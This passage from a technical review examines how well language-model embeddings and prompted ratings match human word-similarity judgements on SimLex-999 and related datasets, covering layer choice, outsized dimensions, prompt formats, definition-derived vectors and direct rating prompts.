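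| Model | 10,000 sentences | 100,000 sentences | 1,000,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.457 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.513 (3) |
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 0.450 (0) | 0.496 (0) | 0.532 (18) |
| XLNet, 24 layers | 0.505 (0) | 0.550 (6) | 0.587 (9) |

The sentence counts are totals for all 2,005 words in four datasets, so a million sentences is about 500 per word on average. Common words got many more, and a rare word with no sentences was given the bare-word vector. The layers in brackets are the ones that did best on SimLex-999 itself, so the scores are slightly inflated.

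The best layer to take a word's vector from is deeper when the vector is averaged over more sentences. Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to the later layers, where a word's hidden state varies more from one sentence to the next. Averaging over more sentences cancels more of that variation.

Averaging still mixes a word's senses. The average for "mouse" lies between the vectors for the animal and the device, depending on how often Wikipedia mentions each. A person rating "mouse" and "rat" can tell from "rat" that "mouse" means the animal, but the average is the same whatever word "mouse" is paired with.

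An alternative that takes less computation is to put every word in the same sentence, such as "What is the meaning of the word mouse?" Two studies from 2026 compared this method with averaging over 50 sentences and got opposite results. Tikhomirova and Wulff recovered more about the words from the average. Schiekiera and colleagues had models pick the words most closely related to a cue, using 5,000 nouns, and checked how well the similarities between hidden states matched those choices. The correlation, averaged over layers and models, was 0.35 for the average over sentences, 0.43 for the fixed question, and 0.46 when the hidden states came from the word inside the choice task's instructions.

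Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the average mixing senses and topics. That may be right, but their test also favours the fixed question, because the models made their choices in response to a similar instruction with no sentence around the cue. The two studies also measured different things. Concreteness is a property of a single word, and 50 sentences should give a fuller picture of it, while the closeness of two words depends more on which senses are meant. Neither study used SimLex-999.

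The surrounding text also affects which layer is best. In Schiekiera and colleagues' results, the match peaked about 30% of the way through the layers for the fixed question and the task instructions, and about 72% for the average, so a layer that works well with one method can be a poor choice for another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports SimLex-999 results for another method, which takes the hidden state from a definition and leaves out the word.

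### When a few dimensions decide the cosine

Whichever layer the vectors come from, the last step is usually to compute their cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so one very large term can outweigh the rest. In transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the cosine can depend on a handful of dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed how much each vector dimension contributed to cosine similarity across 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In word2vec, the largest contribution from a single dimension was about 3% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99%. At XLNet's last layer, the outsized dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

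An outsized dimension does little harm if it has the same value for every word. Suppose that this value is $c$, and that $u$ and $v$ are the remaining parts of the two vectors. When $c$ is large,

$$\cos\theta \approx 1 - \frac{|u-v|^2}{2c^2}$$

All the cosines are close to 1, but their order still follows the distance between the words in the remaining dimensions, so the score on SimLex-999 barely drops.

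The outsized dimension becomes a problem when its value varies from word to word, because that variation then determines how word pairs rank by cosine. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the largest dimensions, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

| Vectors | Largest dimension deleted | Three largest deleted |
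|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2, last layer | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| XLNet, last layer | 2.8% | 2.4% |

For BERT, removing one of the vector's 768 dimensions almost completely changed which pairs counted as close. The dimensions that dominate the cosine have little to do with meaning and respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, against 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. A bare word occupies that position in any model that does not add a start marker, which may partly explain why bare words do badly. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions, so the cosine mostly reflected dimensions that the models hardly used.

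Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without these dimensions and found the results extremely sensitive to their removal, which casts some doubt on the 5% figure from 2019.

### Standardising and ranking

One repair is to standardise the vectors. Using a large sample of text, compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each dimension, then replace every value $x_i$ by

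$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A dimension that ranges over hundreds then counts for no more than one that ranges over tenths.

Another repair, which needs no sample of text, is to replace each vector's values by their ranks before comparing. Correlating the ranks gives Spearman's ρ between the two vectors, the same statistic used in the final score to compare a model with the human ratings. For example, the invented vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine above 0.999, even though their last three numbers run in opposite orders. Their ranks, (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), correlate at only 0.2. The outsized dimension still ranks highest in both vectors, but with 768 dimensions one shared rank makes almost no difference.

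Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardising and ranks, along with two other repairs: subtracting the mean alone, and subtracting the mean and then removing the seven directions in which the vectors vary most. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the results with human ratings in four datasets, including SimLex-999. Standardising worked best and helped everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Ranks helped in every layer of every model, though often by less. Subtracting the mean did not fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it centres the outsized dimension on zero without reducing its variation. Since the published comparison averages over the four datasets, the gain on SimLex-999 alone could be larger or smaller.

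After standardising, the late layers matched human ratings at least as well as the middle layers did. That seems to contradict Tikhomirova and Wulff, who found late layers weak. Their models are newer and much larger, and they used regressions, which can learn to give an outsized dimension little weight. So outsized dimensions probably don't fully explain the weakness they found.

The evidence on outsized dimensions in newer models is indirect. Mahajan and colleagues found that random word pairs had higher cosines in many large language models than in older models. Subtracting the mean brought the average cosine close to zero for ADA-002 and Gecko-001, but only reduced it for models such as LLaMA and Mistral. Subtracting the mean makes the average dot product about zero, so if the average cosine is still above zero, the excess must come from differences in vector length. If a few words lie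 far from the rest, they pull the mean towards them, leaving all the other words on the same side of it. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the mean in all eight of their models as a precaution. Based on the older evidence, also dividing by the standard deviation would be safer.

### Text-embedding models

Users of a text-embedding model do not have to choose a layer. Developers train the model to turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. But a single word is again an unusual input, because the training texts are mostly sentences. Companies that sell these models do not say how they trained them, and users cannot inspect the layers or easily tell how a word was split into tokens. The vector represents the whole input, so any other text sent with the word affects it.

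*One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested how much the choice of format matters by giving seven text-embedding models every word of SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and MEN in eight formats. Four were the bare word and the word with a space before it, after it, or on both sides. The other four put "the word", "word:", "meaning:" or "Represent the semantic concept:" in front. The SimLex-999 scores are below, with each model's best in bold.

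| Format | embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | BGE-large-en-v1.5 (BAAI) | voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | all-mpnet-base-v2 (open source) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare word | 0.600 | 0.502 | 0.566 | 0.568 | −0.071 | 0.536 | 0.286 |
| Space before | 0.599 | 0.523 | 0.486 | 0.568 | 0.086 | 0.536 | 0.495 |
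| Space after | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.564 | 0.568 | 0.143 | 0.536 | 0.419 |
| Space on both sides | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.586 | 0.568 | 0.391 | 0.536 | 0.474 |
| the word | 0.641 | 0.594 | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.289 | 0.530 | 0.450 |
| word: | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.547 | **0.650** | 0.426 | **0.576** | 0.432 |
| meaning: | 0.667 | **0.671** | 0.628 | 0.641 | 0.457 | 0.569 | 0.530 |
| Represent… | **0.692** | 0.612 | **0.654** | 0.619 | **0.587** | 0.510 | **0.567** |

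When given bare words, voyage-3 ranked the pairs in an order unrelated to the human ranking. Adding a four-word instruction raised its score to 0.587. Adding a single space before the word raised Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 0.286 to 0.495. Ranjan attributes the effect of spaces to the tokenizers, since some treat "cat" and " cat" as different tokens and others strip the space. Ranjan suggests that the longer prompts work by making the input more like a sentence or by signaling that the word's meaning matters, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

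Extra words can also lower a model's score. Four of the seven added formats did so for text-embedding-3-large, and "Represent the semantic concept:" was the best format for four of the models but the worst for all-mpnet-base-v2. The ranking of the models also depends on the format. With "meaning:" in front of the word, text-embedding-3-small comes first, and with the longer instruction it comes fourth.

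Ranjan's headline figures use the format that scored best for each model on the test pairs. The full tables allow a rough check of how much this inflates the results. Choosing each model's format by its score on MEN instead would have left six of the seven models within 0.003 of their best SimLex-999 scores. Only Qwen3-Embedding-8B would have dropped by more, from 0.567 to 0.474. So choosing the format on the test pairs explains little of the gain for most models.

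### Do prompts bring out similarity?

Ranjan notes that the gains were largest on SimLex-999 and suggests that prompts help models separate similar words from merely associated ones. The results for most of the models hardly support this. BGE-large-en-v1.5 gained 0.082 on SimLex-999 and 0.081 on MEN, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B gained 0.281 and 0.269. Voyage-3 gained more on MEN. Prompts seem mostly to improve the vectors overall.

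The clearest exception is embed-english-v3.0. Adding "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised its score by 0.092 on SimLex-999 but lowered it by 0.066 on WordSim-353 and 0.020 on MEN. This pattern is consistent with a shift from relatedness towards similarity, but it appeared in only one of seven models.

Several models still score much lower on similarity datasets than on relatedness datasets. Text-embedding-3-large's best scores were 0.654 on SimLex-999 and 0.855 on MEN. Some of that gap reflects the easier pairs in MEN, but word2vec showed the same pattern.

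Ranjan calls 0.692 the best result for a pure embedding method, well ahead of 0.48 for the best static vectors in the comparison. The comparison leaves out vectors that draw on outside knowledge, except ConceptNet Numberbatch, listed at 0.64. The paraphrase vectors of Wieting and colleagues had reached 0.685 by 2015, and counter-fitting raised them to 0.74. The distinction between pure and assisted methods is also unclear here, because open models in the Sentence-BERT family learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled, for instance by whether one follows from the other. This is closer to learning from paraphrases than from plain text, and the commercial models may have been trained in a similar way.

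### Forty prompts for each task

Eight formats are still a small sample of what someone might type. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets on six embedding models that accept instructions. Three language models wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked that the prompts made sense. The tasks were search, classification, clustering and sentence similarity, with no word pairs. The largest model had 0.6 billion parameters.

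Scores usually varied by 2 to 6% of their average from prompt to prompt, but for the BGE models on some tasks the variation reached 30 to 45%. Most models' published scores were above the median over all the prompts. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst, including bge-small, which is normally last.

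Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend reporting the spread of scores over many prompts alongside any single score. Across Ranjan's eight formats, the SimLex-999 scores of BGE-large-en-v1.5, which Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tested, range from 0.568 to 0.650. The scores of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is more than ten times the size of any model in Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's study, range from 0.286 to 0.567.

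## How closely do concepts inferred from definitions match the ratings?

The extraction methods in the previous section all start from a word, so each vector mixes the word's senses. Another method starts from a definition that doesn't contain the word. For example, the model reads "a small open container for drinking", and the researcher takes the model's vector just before it answers "cup".

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested these definition-derived vectors on SimLex-999 in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* and found a correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings, higher than for any embedding in the earlier sections. *PNAS* later published the study as *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, with more baselines and some changed figures.

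### Naming a concept from its definition

A reverse dictionary takes a definition and returns the word. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used this old task to probe language models. The prompt lists examples such as "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ moon" and ends with a new definition and an arrow. The model then continues the text. Xu and colleagues used only base models, which are trained just to predict the next token. These models have not learned to follow instructions, so the examples have to show them the task.

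Most of the tests used THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with a definition and several pictures for each. The main model was Meta's LLaMA3-70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. It gave the right word, or a listed synonym, for 79.5% of the objects after one example and 89.5% after 24, with little improvement beyond that. On a broader set of 21,402 WordNet concepts, which included verbs, adjectives and adverbs, it reached 71.6%. SimLex-999 is more like this broader set than like THINGS, so the model would probably fail to name a fair number of its words. Even when the model's first choice of word is wrong, its vector can still be close to the right one.

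LLaMA3-70B has almost certainly seen WordNet's definitions during training, so it might have memorized which word goes with each one. To check that the results did not depend on one wording, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three new definitions of each object, and LLaMA3-70B still named 83.0% correctly. They also tried to mislead the model with an example that paired the definition being tested with a wrong answer, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other objects, it switched to the right word. The smaller LLaMA3-8B never fully recovered from the misleading example.

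Xu and colleagues also shuffled the words of each definition. When every word was out of place, the model's accuracy at naming the object fell from 89.5% to 77.5%. The drop shows that the model is sensitive to sentence structure, as they conclude. But the model still named most objects correctly from scrambled definitions, so it gets most of the information it needs from the individual words.

### The vector at the arrow

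The vector for a concept is the hidden state at the final arrow, in the second-to-last layer. The arrow is the last token before the answer, so its hidden state has to contain the information the model uses to choose the word. This avoids two problems from the previous section. A word that the tokenizer splits, like "kitten", needs no averaging, because the arrow comes before all of its pieces. The definition of a small rodent also distinguishes that sense of "mouse" from the other before the model produces a word.

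Late layers did badly in Tikhomirova and Wulff's tests, perhaps because they serve to predict the next word. That may make a late layer a useful choice in a reverse dictionary, where the next word is the name of the concept.

It may also explain why these vectors capture similarity. If the hidden state at the arrow mostly encodes which words could come next, definitions that call for the same names will produce similar vectors. A definition of a mug or a cup makes both "mug" and "cup" likely answers, but not "coffee". The SimLex-999 raters were judging something close to whether one word could replace another, since their instructions explained similarity through synonyms. Xu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but one could do so by checking whether the model's probabilities for the possible answers rank the word pairs as well as the vectors do.

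The examples in the prompt could also affect the vectors. To measure this, Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two sets of vectors for the same items by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities. Their reference was the table that LLaMA3-70B produced after 120 examples. The table after one example correlated with it at 0.800, and the table after 24 examples at 0.970. So with about two dozen examples, the choice of examples has little effect.

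### The scores on SimLex-999

For SimLex-999, both the examples and the definitions came from WordNet. The comparison included three kinds of older vectors. FastText provides static word vectors, here 300-dimensional. DeConf uses WordNet to split a static vector into one for each sense of the word. The BERT vectors are averages over every occurrence of the word in a large text collection.

| Vectors | What represents the word | SimLex-999 |
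|---|---|---|
| FastText | one static vector | 0.464 |
| DeConf | one vector per sense | 0.513 |
| BERT | average over occurrences | 0.581 |
| LLaMA3-70B, 72 examples | hidden state after a definition | 0.776 |

The paper gives the last figure as 0.776 ± 0.007. The 0.007 measures how much the score varied over five runs, each with a different random set of examples in the prompt. It doesn't include the larger uncertainty from the choice of the 999 pairs. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval over pairs of roughly 0.75 to 0.80.

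That interval is well above the scores of FastText, DeConf and BERT, so the advantage over them is real. It includes both the 0.76 of Recski and colleagues' regression and 0.78, the average correlation between one human rater and the mean of the rest. The definition-derived vectors therefore match the average rating about as closely as a typical rater does, but are still well below the noise ceiling.

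### Ranks in place of cosines

Xu and colleagues obtained the score of 0.776 by using Spearman's ρ, rather than cosine, to measure the similarity between two words' LLaMA3-70B hidden states, each a vector of 8,192 numbers. Comparing vectors by rank is one of the repairs for outsized dimensions described in the previous section.

Xu and colleagues scored both measures on SimLex-999 and on MTurk-771, the relatedness set by Halawi and colleagues. These are the results for LLaMA3-70B with 48 examples and for FastText:

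| Vectors | Measure | SimLex-999 (similarity) | MTurk-771 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | cosine | 0.705 ± 0.013 | 0.668 ± 0.008 |
| LLaMA3-70B | ranks | 0.771 ± 0.009 | 0.755 ± 0.005 |
| FastText | cosine | 0.464 | 0.753 |
| FastText | ranks | 0.459 | 0.745 |

They chose the rank measure after seeing these numbers, so they used the test ratings to choose part of the method. The effect on the score is probably small, because there were only two measures to choose between and MTurk-771 alone would have led to the same choice. The FastText baseline also kept its better measure, cosine, which gave it a slightly higher score. Going from 48 examples to 72 added only 0.005, which is less than the variation between runs.

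### Does the cosine capture similarity "instead of relatedness"?

From the same numbers, Xu and colleagues conclude that the cosine "captures genuine semantic similarity instead of relatedness", while the rank measure reflects both. Their evidence for the claim about the cosine is that it scores 0.705 on SimLex-999 and 0.668 on MTurk-771. The gap is small, and the two datasets contain different word pairs, which weakens the comparison. Using Fisher's method for both scores, chance in the choice of pairs would produce a difference this large about one time in seven if the cosine were equally good at both.

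The cosine's score of 0.668 on MTurk-771, a relatedness set, also suggests that it picks up a good deal of relatedness. Similar things are usually related too, so a measure of pure similarity would still correlate somewhat with the MTurk-771 ratings. WordSim-353 gives an idea of how much. When Hill and colleagues had new people rate its pairs for similarity, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.76. If similarity and relatedness overlap to the same degree in MTurk-771, and the cosine's errors are independent of relatedness, then a cosine that scores 0.705 on similarity should score about 0.705 × 0.76 = 0.54 on relatedness. A cosine with no sensitivity to relatedness would reach 0.668 only if the overlap were about 0.95. The estimate is rough because nobody has collected similarity ratings for MTurk-771.

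The switch to ranks raised the SimLex-999 score by 0.066 and the MTurk-771 score by 0.087. A simpler explanation than added relatedness is that outsized dimensions were hurting both scores and ranks reduced the damage, as in the older transformers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. If ranks had mainly added relatedness, pairs like clothes and closet should have moved up the list, and the SimLex-999 score should have stayed the same or fallen. Xu and colleagues also give sensitivity to outliers as a reason to doubt the cosine. FastText's scores are nearly the same under both measures, which fits this explanation because static vectors of this kind have no dominant dimension. Standardising the dimensions of the LLaMA3-70B vectors before taking cosines would test the explanation. If both scores then rose to the level of the rank measure, the difference between cosine and ranks would have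 little to do with similarity and relatedness.

The table has better evidence that definition-derived vectors track similarity. On MTurk-771, which measures relatedness, the definition-derived vectors from LLaMA3-70B with ranks scored 0.755, about the same as FastText's 0.753. On SimLex-999, which measures similarity, they scored 0.771 and FastText scored 0.464. The paraphrase vectors of Wieting and colleagues showed a milder version of this pattern, with a large gain on SimLex-999 and a small one on relatedness.

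These vectors pass the first check in the section on similarity and relatedness, which compares scores on two kinds of dataset. The other checks, which are the score on the most associated third, the partial correlation with association held constant, and the ranking of opposites, need more than one overall figure for the 999 pairs. The ranking of opposites would be the most interesting. WordNet defines "hot" largely as having a high temperature and "cold" as having a low one, so their definitions are mostly the same. A method that relied on the words in a definition would place the two close together, while one that relied on which words fit the definition might keep them further apart, because "cold" fits the definition of "hot" poorly.

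### What the baselines were given

The gap of 0.195 between BERT and LLaMA3-70B reflects differences in both the models and their inputs. LLaMA3-70B is much larger and was trained on far more text. Its vector for a word also comes from a definition someone wrote, while BERT's comes from sentences that happen to contain the word. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the definition.

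The definitions could be contributing a lot to the match with the ratings, because they already separate much of similarity from association. A dictionary definition usually names the kind of thing and then adds what sets it apart from others of that kind. WordNet defines clothing as a covering that people wear on the body, and a closet as a small room or cabinet for storage. These definitions show that the two things are unlike each other, even though they often occur together.

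Three more baselines would show how much of the score this accounts for. The first would average the FastText vectors of the words in each definition. This method ignores word order, but it might still score fairly well, since LLaMA3-70B could name 77.5% of the THINGS objects from shuffled definitions. The second would give a text-embedding model the same definitions, which would suit it better than the single words that Ranjan tested. The third would keep LLaMA3-70B but replace the definitions with the bare words, or with sentences that contain them.

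Until someone runs these comparisons, 0.776 is best read as the score of a large language model with a dictionary. That makes it comparable to the 2010s systems that used WordNet or lists of paraphrases, which scored between 0.69 and 0.76. Its one clear advantage over them is that Xu and colleagues adjusted nothing in LLaMA3-70B and only put the definitions in the prompt, though many of the definitions were probably in the model's training text as well. By contrast, Recski and colleagues fitted their system to the SimLex-999 ratings, and Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted their vectors with a list of opposites.

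### When two words share a definition

WordNet groups synonyms into a single entry with one definition. "Student" and "pupil" share an entry, which is defined as a learner enrolled at a school or similar institution. If the method gives both words this definition, the model receives the same prompt for each and produces the same vector. Their similarity is then exactly 1, which puts the pair at the top of the model's ranking. People also rated student and pupil as one of the most similar pairs, so the method gets the pair almost exactly right, even though the model doesn't have to recognise that the two words are similar.

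Whether this happened depends on how Xu and colleagues matched the words of SimLex-999 to WordNet entries, which they do not explain. They say only that description–word pairs from WordNet provided the context. They count 1,028 concepts in SimLex-999, which is also the number of different words in the set, so they probably used the same definition for a word wherever it occurred. The study's code would show which definition they used.

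Shared definitions would have a modest effect on the score. If 50 pairs shared a definition, and the model would otherwise have ranked each of them 200 places too low, correcting those ranks would add about 6 × 50 × 200² / 999³, or 0.012, to ρ. Shared definitions could therefore affect whether this method really beats the 0.76 of Recski and colleagues, but they could not explain the gap between its 0.776 and BERT's 0.581.

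Most English words have several WordNet entries, so the score depends on how the method chooses between them. If it always takes the first sense listed, it will sometimes describe a different sense from the one raters had in mind, which would lower the score. If it takes the closest pair of senses, as raters do when they see "mouse" beside "rat", the score would rise. The reported score could therefore understate or overstate what the method can do. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish the definitions used along with the score.

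### Choosing the odd one out

SimLex-999 contains ratings of words, but the THINGS database also includes judgements about pictures. Participants saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, implying that the other two were the most alike. Xu and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B produce a vector from each object's definition, computed the three pairwise similarities, and took the object outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. They did this for 1,000 triplets that several people had judged, for which random guessing would be right a third of the time.

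The published paper gives LLaMA3-70B an accuracy of 52.41%, against a noise ceiling of 67.67%. The preprint gave 63.20% and described it as close to the ceiling. The difference is probably because the preprint compared the model with the majority choice for each triplet, whereas the ceiling reflects how consistently individual people choose. If 68% of people pick the same object for each triplet, a perfect model would match 68% of individual choices but 100% of majority choices, so accuracy against majorities is not comparable with this ceiling. A model that matches the majority 63.20% of the time should match individuals about 49% of the time, or somewhat more if it does best on the triplets that people agree about. This is close to the published figure.

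By the published figures, LLaMA3-70B's score is a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. FastText scored 48.10%, about 15 points lower, and the preprint's comparison of the two is still informative because both were scored against the same majority choices. The human judgments in this test involved no words and no instructions about synonyms, so the advantage of definition-derived vectors is not limited to SimLex-999.

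LLaMA3-70B's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of judgement. Other researchers had used about 4.1 million odd-one-out choices to build 66 dimensions that predict how people choose, and annotators had labelled them with terms such as "animal-related", "food-related" or "red". Xu and colleagues counted how often the model failed on triplets where a given dimension had decided the human choice, and measured how well its vectors predicted each dimension. The vectors predicted dimensions for kinds of object and their uses well, those for shape and texture less well, and those for colour worst.

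Xu and colleagues suggest that text is an inefficient source of such information or may lack it altogether. They cite research showing that people blind from birth differ a good deal from sighted people in what they know about colours. A separate team, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), reached a similar view with a different method in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared how people and models represent about 4,442 words and found the models weak on features that depend on the senses and on movement.

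The definitions may also be part of the reason. Few definitions of everyday objects mention colour, and a model can name an object without working out its colour. The participants, however, saw photographs, which showed the colour of every object. LLaMA3-70B might have learned that bananas and lemons are both yellow without this having much effect on its vectors at the arrow. Adding a typical colour to each definition, or asking the model about colour directly, would show whether the knowledge is missing or only absent from this vector.

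### Categories and scales

In another test, Xu and colleagues used the vectors to sort objects into categories such as animals, clothing, tools and vehicles. For each object, they averaged the vectors of the other members of every category and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. In the preprint, with 18 categories and 1,112 objects, LLaMA3-70B was right for 92.25% of the objects and FastText for 77.88%. The published paper reports 90.64% for LLaMA3-70B and adds a second set of 23 categories. LLaMA3-70B beat every baseline on both sets.

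The definitions give a large advantage in this test. A definition of a violin will usually state that it is a musical instrument, which is the answer, while FastText has to infer the category from the contexts in which people write about violins. Its result of nearly 78% is impressive, and much of the remaining gap may exist because only the definition-based method is given the category name.

The last behavioural test covered ratings of individual features, such as size or speed. A cheetah is near the top for speed among animals but in the middle for size, and a single similarity score cannot represent both. For 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and size or cities and cost, the prompt gave the model the two extreme cases with their ratings and then asked for the rating of another item. Xu and colleagues took the hidden state at the arrow as before, drew a line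 from the vector of the lowest case to that of the highest, and measured where the other items fell along it. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.817, and the correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. It was lowest for clothing rated by age. FastText did worse on most combinations.

Here the definition is a question whose answer is a number from 1 to 5, and the arrow marks the point where the model is about to answer. This makes the test closer to asking a model for its ratings than to comparing embeddings.

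### Other models and the brain

Xu and colleagues repeated the naming task with 66 other open models and found that the better a model was at naming objects, the more its table of pairwise similarities resembled LLaMA3-70B's (ρ = 0.870). They also used LLaMA3-70B's vectors to predict brain activity in three people who had looked at pictures of 720 of the THINGS objects in a scanner. The vectors explained considerably more of the activity across the visual areas than FastText's did.

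## Do language models give human-like ratings when asked, and do their answers agree with their embeddings?

Researchers can get a similarity score for "cup" and "mug" from a language model by computing the cosine between the two words' vectors, as in the two preceding sections, or by showing the model both words and asking for a number. The two scores can differ because the model bases its answer on a text that contains both words and the question, while the cosine does not depend on the question.

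In English, language models' written ratings match human ratings better than embeddings do. GPT-4's ratings reached 0.86 on SimLex-999 in Trott's test, compared with 0.776 for the definition-derived vectors of Xu and colleagues and 0.692 for the best text-embedding model in Ranjan's test.

### Asking for a number

Trott's prompt contained the instructions, one pair of words, and a line for GPT-4's rating. Trott submitted each pair separately so that one answer could not influence the next, and set the model to always give its most probable answer.

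GPT-4's remaining errors were larger for concrete words than for abstract ones, and larger for verbs than for adjectives. Some of the largest were for wife–husband, south–north and groom–bride. Mrkšić and colleagues had found the last two among the "false synonyms" of static vectors eight years earlier. On SimVerb-3500, the larger set of verb pairs by Gerz and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.81 and rated opposites an average of 2.53 points higher than people did. It also overrated pairs such as die–kill and win–defeat, which describe two sides of one event.

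*Prompting Instruction-tuned LLMs for Semantic Similarity Values* (Snelder, Huang and Bloem, 2026) compares several models and prompting methods on the English, Dutch and Mandarin versions of SimLex-999. Asking about one pair at a time gave better correlations with human ratings than putting several pairs in one prompt. The best model tested was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI. The models struggled to distinguish similarity from relatedness, as earlier word vectors did.

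The strongest models can only partly be confusing similarity with relatedness. Even on WordSim-353, people's ratings of the two correlate at only 0.76, and SimLex-999 has far more pairs on which they differ. A model that answered every SimLex-999 question with a relatedness rating should therefore score well below 0.76, and could not reach GPT-4's 0.86.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. *Early Findings in Using LLMs to Assess Semantic Relations Strength* (dos Santos and Leal, 2024) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral with increasingly detailed prompts in English and Portuguese, repeating each query ten times. The paper's results are average Pearson correlations with human ratings over a few datasets of each kind, so they are not directly comparable with Trott's 0.86.

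| Prompt | English, similarity | English, relatedness | Portuguese, similarity | Portuguese, relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request for a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| The same, with each point on the scale explained | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Adapted from the WordSim-353 instructions | 0.84 | 0.71 | | |
| Adapted from the SimLex-999 instructions | 0.90 | | | |
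| New instructions with rated examples | | | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The bare request doesn't define "similar". When the instructions explain it with examples, the average correlation on the English similarity sets rises from 0.55 to 0.90. Some individual scores change much more with the prompt. On one English relatedness set, Mistral Large scored −0.14 with the short request, 0.96 with the explained scale and 0.34 with the WordSim-353 instructions.

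dos Santos and Leal conclude that the models do better in English. With the two prompts they used in both languages, that holds for similarity, where Portuguese is 0.15 lower each time. For relatedness, Portuguese was ahead with one prompt and behind with the other.

Letting the model reason before it gives a number also helps. To choose a model for labeling about 71,000 word pairs, *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) tested candidates on 659 pairs that people had rated for both similarity and relatedness. DeepSeek-V4's similarity ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.828 when it gave scores before reasons, and at 0.879 when it wrote two sentences of reasoning first. For relatedness the gain was smaller, from 0.809 to 0.837. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on similarity (0.885) and worse on relatedness (0.815).

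A model could give nearly the same number for similarity and relatedness and still correlate highly with human ratings of both, because the two sets of human ratings are themselves correlated. High correlations with both are therefore not enough to show that the model distinguishes the two relations. A direct check would test whether the model's similarity ratings correlate more strongly with human similarity ratings than with human relatedness ratings.

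Similarity is also one of the properties on which models' ratings agree best with people's. Among the word properties Trott tested, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was lowest for dominance, a scale psychologists use for a word's emotional tone, at 0.39. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' predictions of a word's memorability were essentially uncorrelated with how well people remembered it. Giving the models a few examples did not help, but after further training on human data they explained more than half of the variance.

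### Vectors and answers in Dutch

Brans and Bloem (2026), in *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*, used both methods on one dataset. They added Dutch to Multi-SimLex, a collection of similarity ratings in 12 languages, by having 100 native speakers rate 1,888 word pairs from 0 to 6. They tested eighteen models of four kinds: static vectors, models like BERT that only read text, models that read one text and write another, and large language models that write text from left to right.

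| Model | Method | Correlation with Dutch ratings (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompt in Dutch | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | prompt in Dutch | 0.753 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompt in Dutch | 0.722 |
| FastText | cosine | 0.485 |
| BERTje (a Dutch BERT) | cosine | 0.468 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | cosine | 0.208 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | cosine | 0.186 |

The average Dutch ratings have a reliability of 0.82 by the measure Brans and Bloem report. As for the English noise ceiling, the highest possible score is the square root of the reliability, about 0.91. GPT-4 scores well below that but far above every cosine similarity.

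The table compares different models as well as different methods. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are available only as services that return text, so nobody outside the companies can compute a cosine from their hidden states. FastText cannot answer a question. The gap between 0.761 and 0.485 therefore combines the effect of asking with the effect of using a much larger model trained on much more text. Because the scores alone cannot separate reasoning from size, they cannot confirm the suggestion in Brans's master's thesis, also called *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*, that large generative models use "dynamic reasoning" when they answer.

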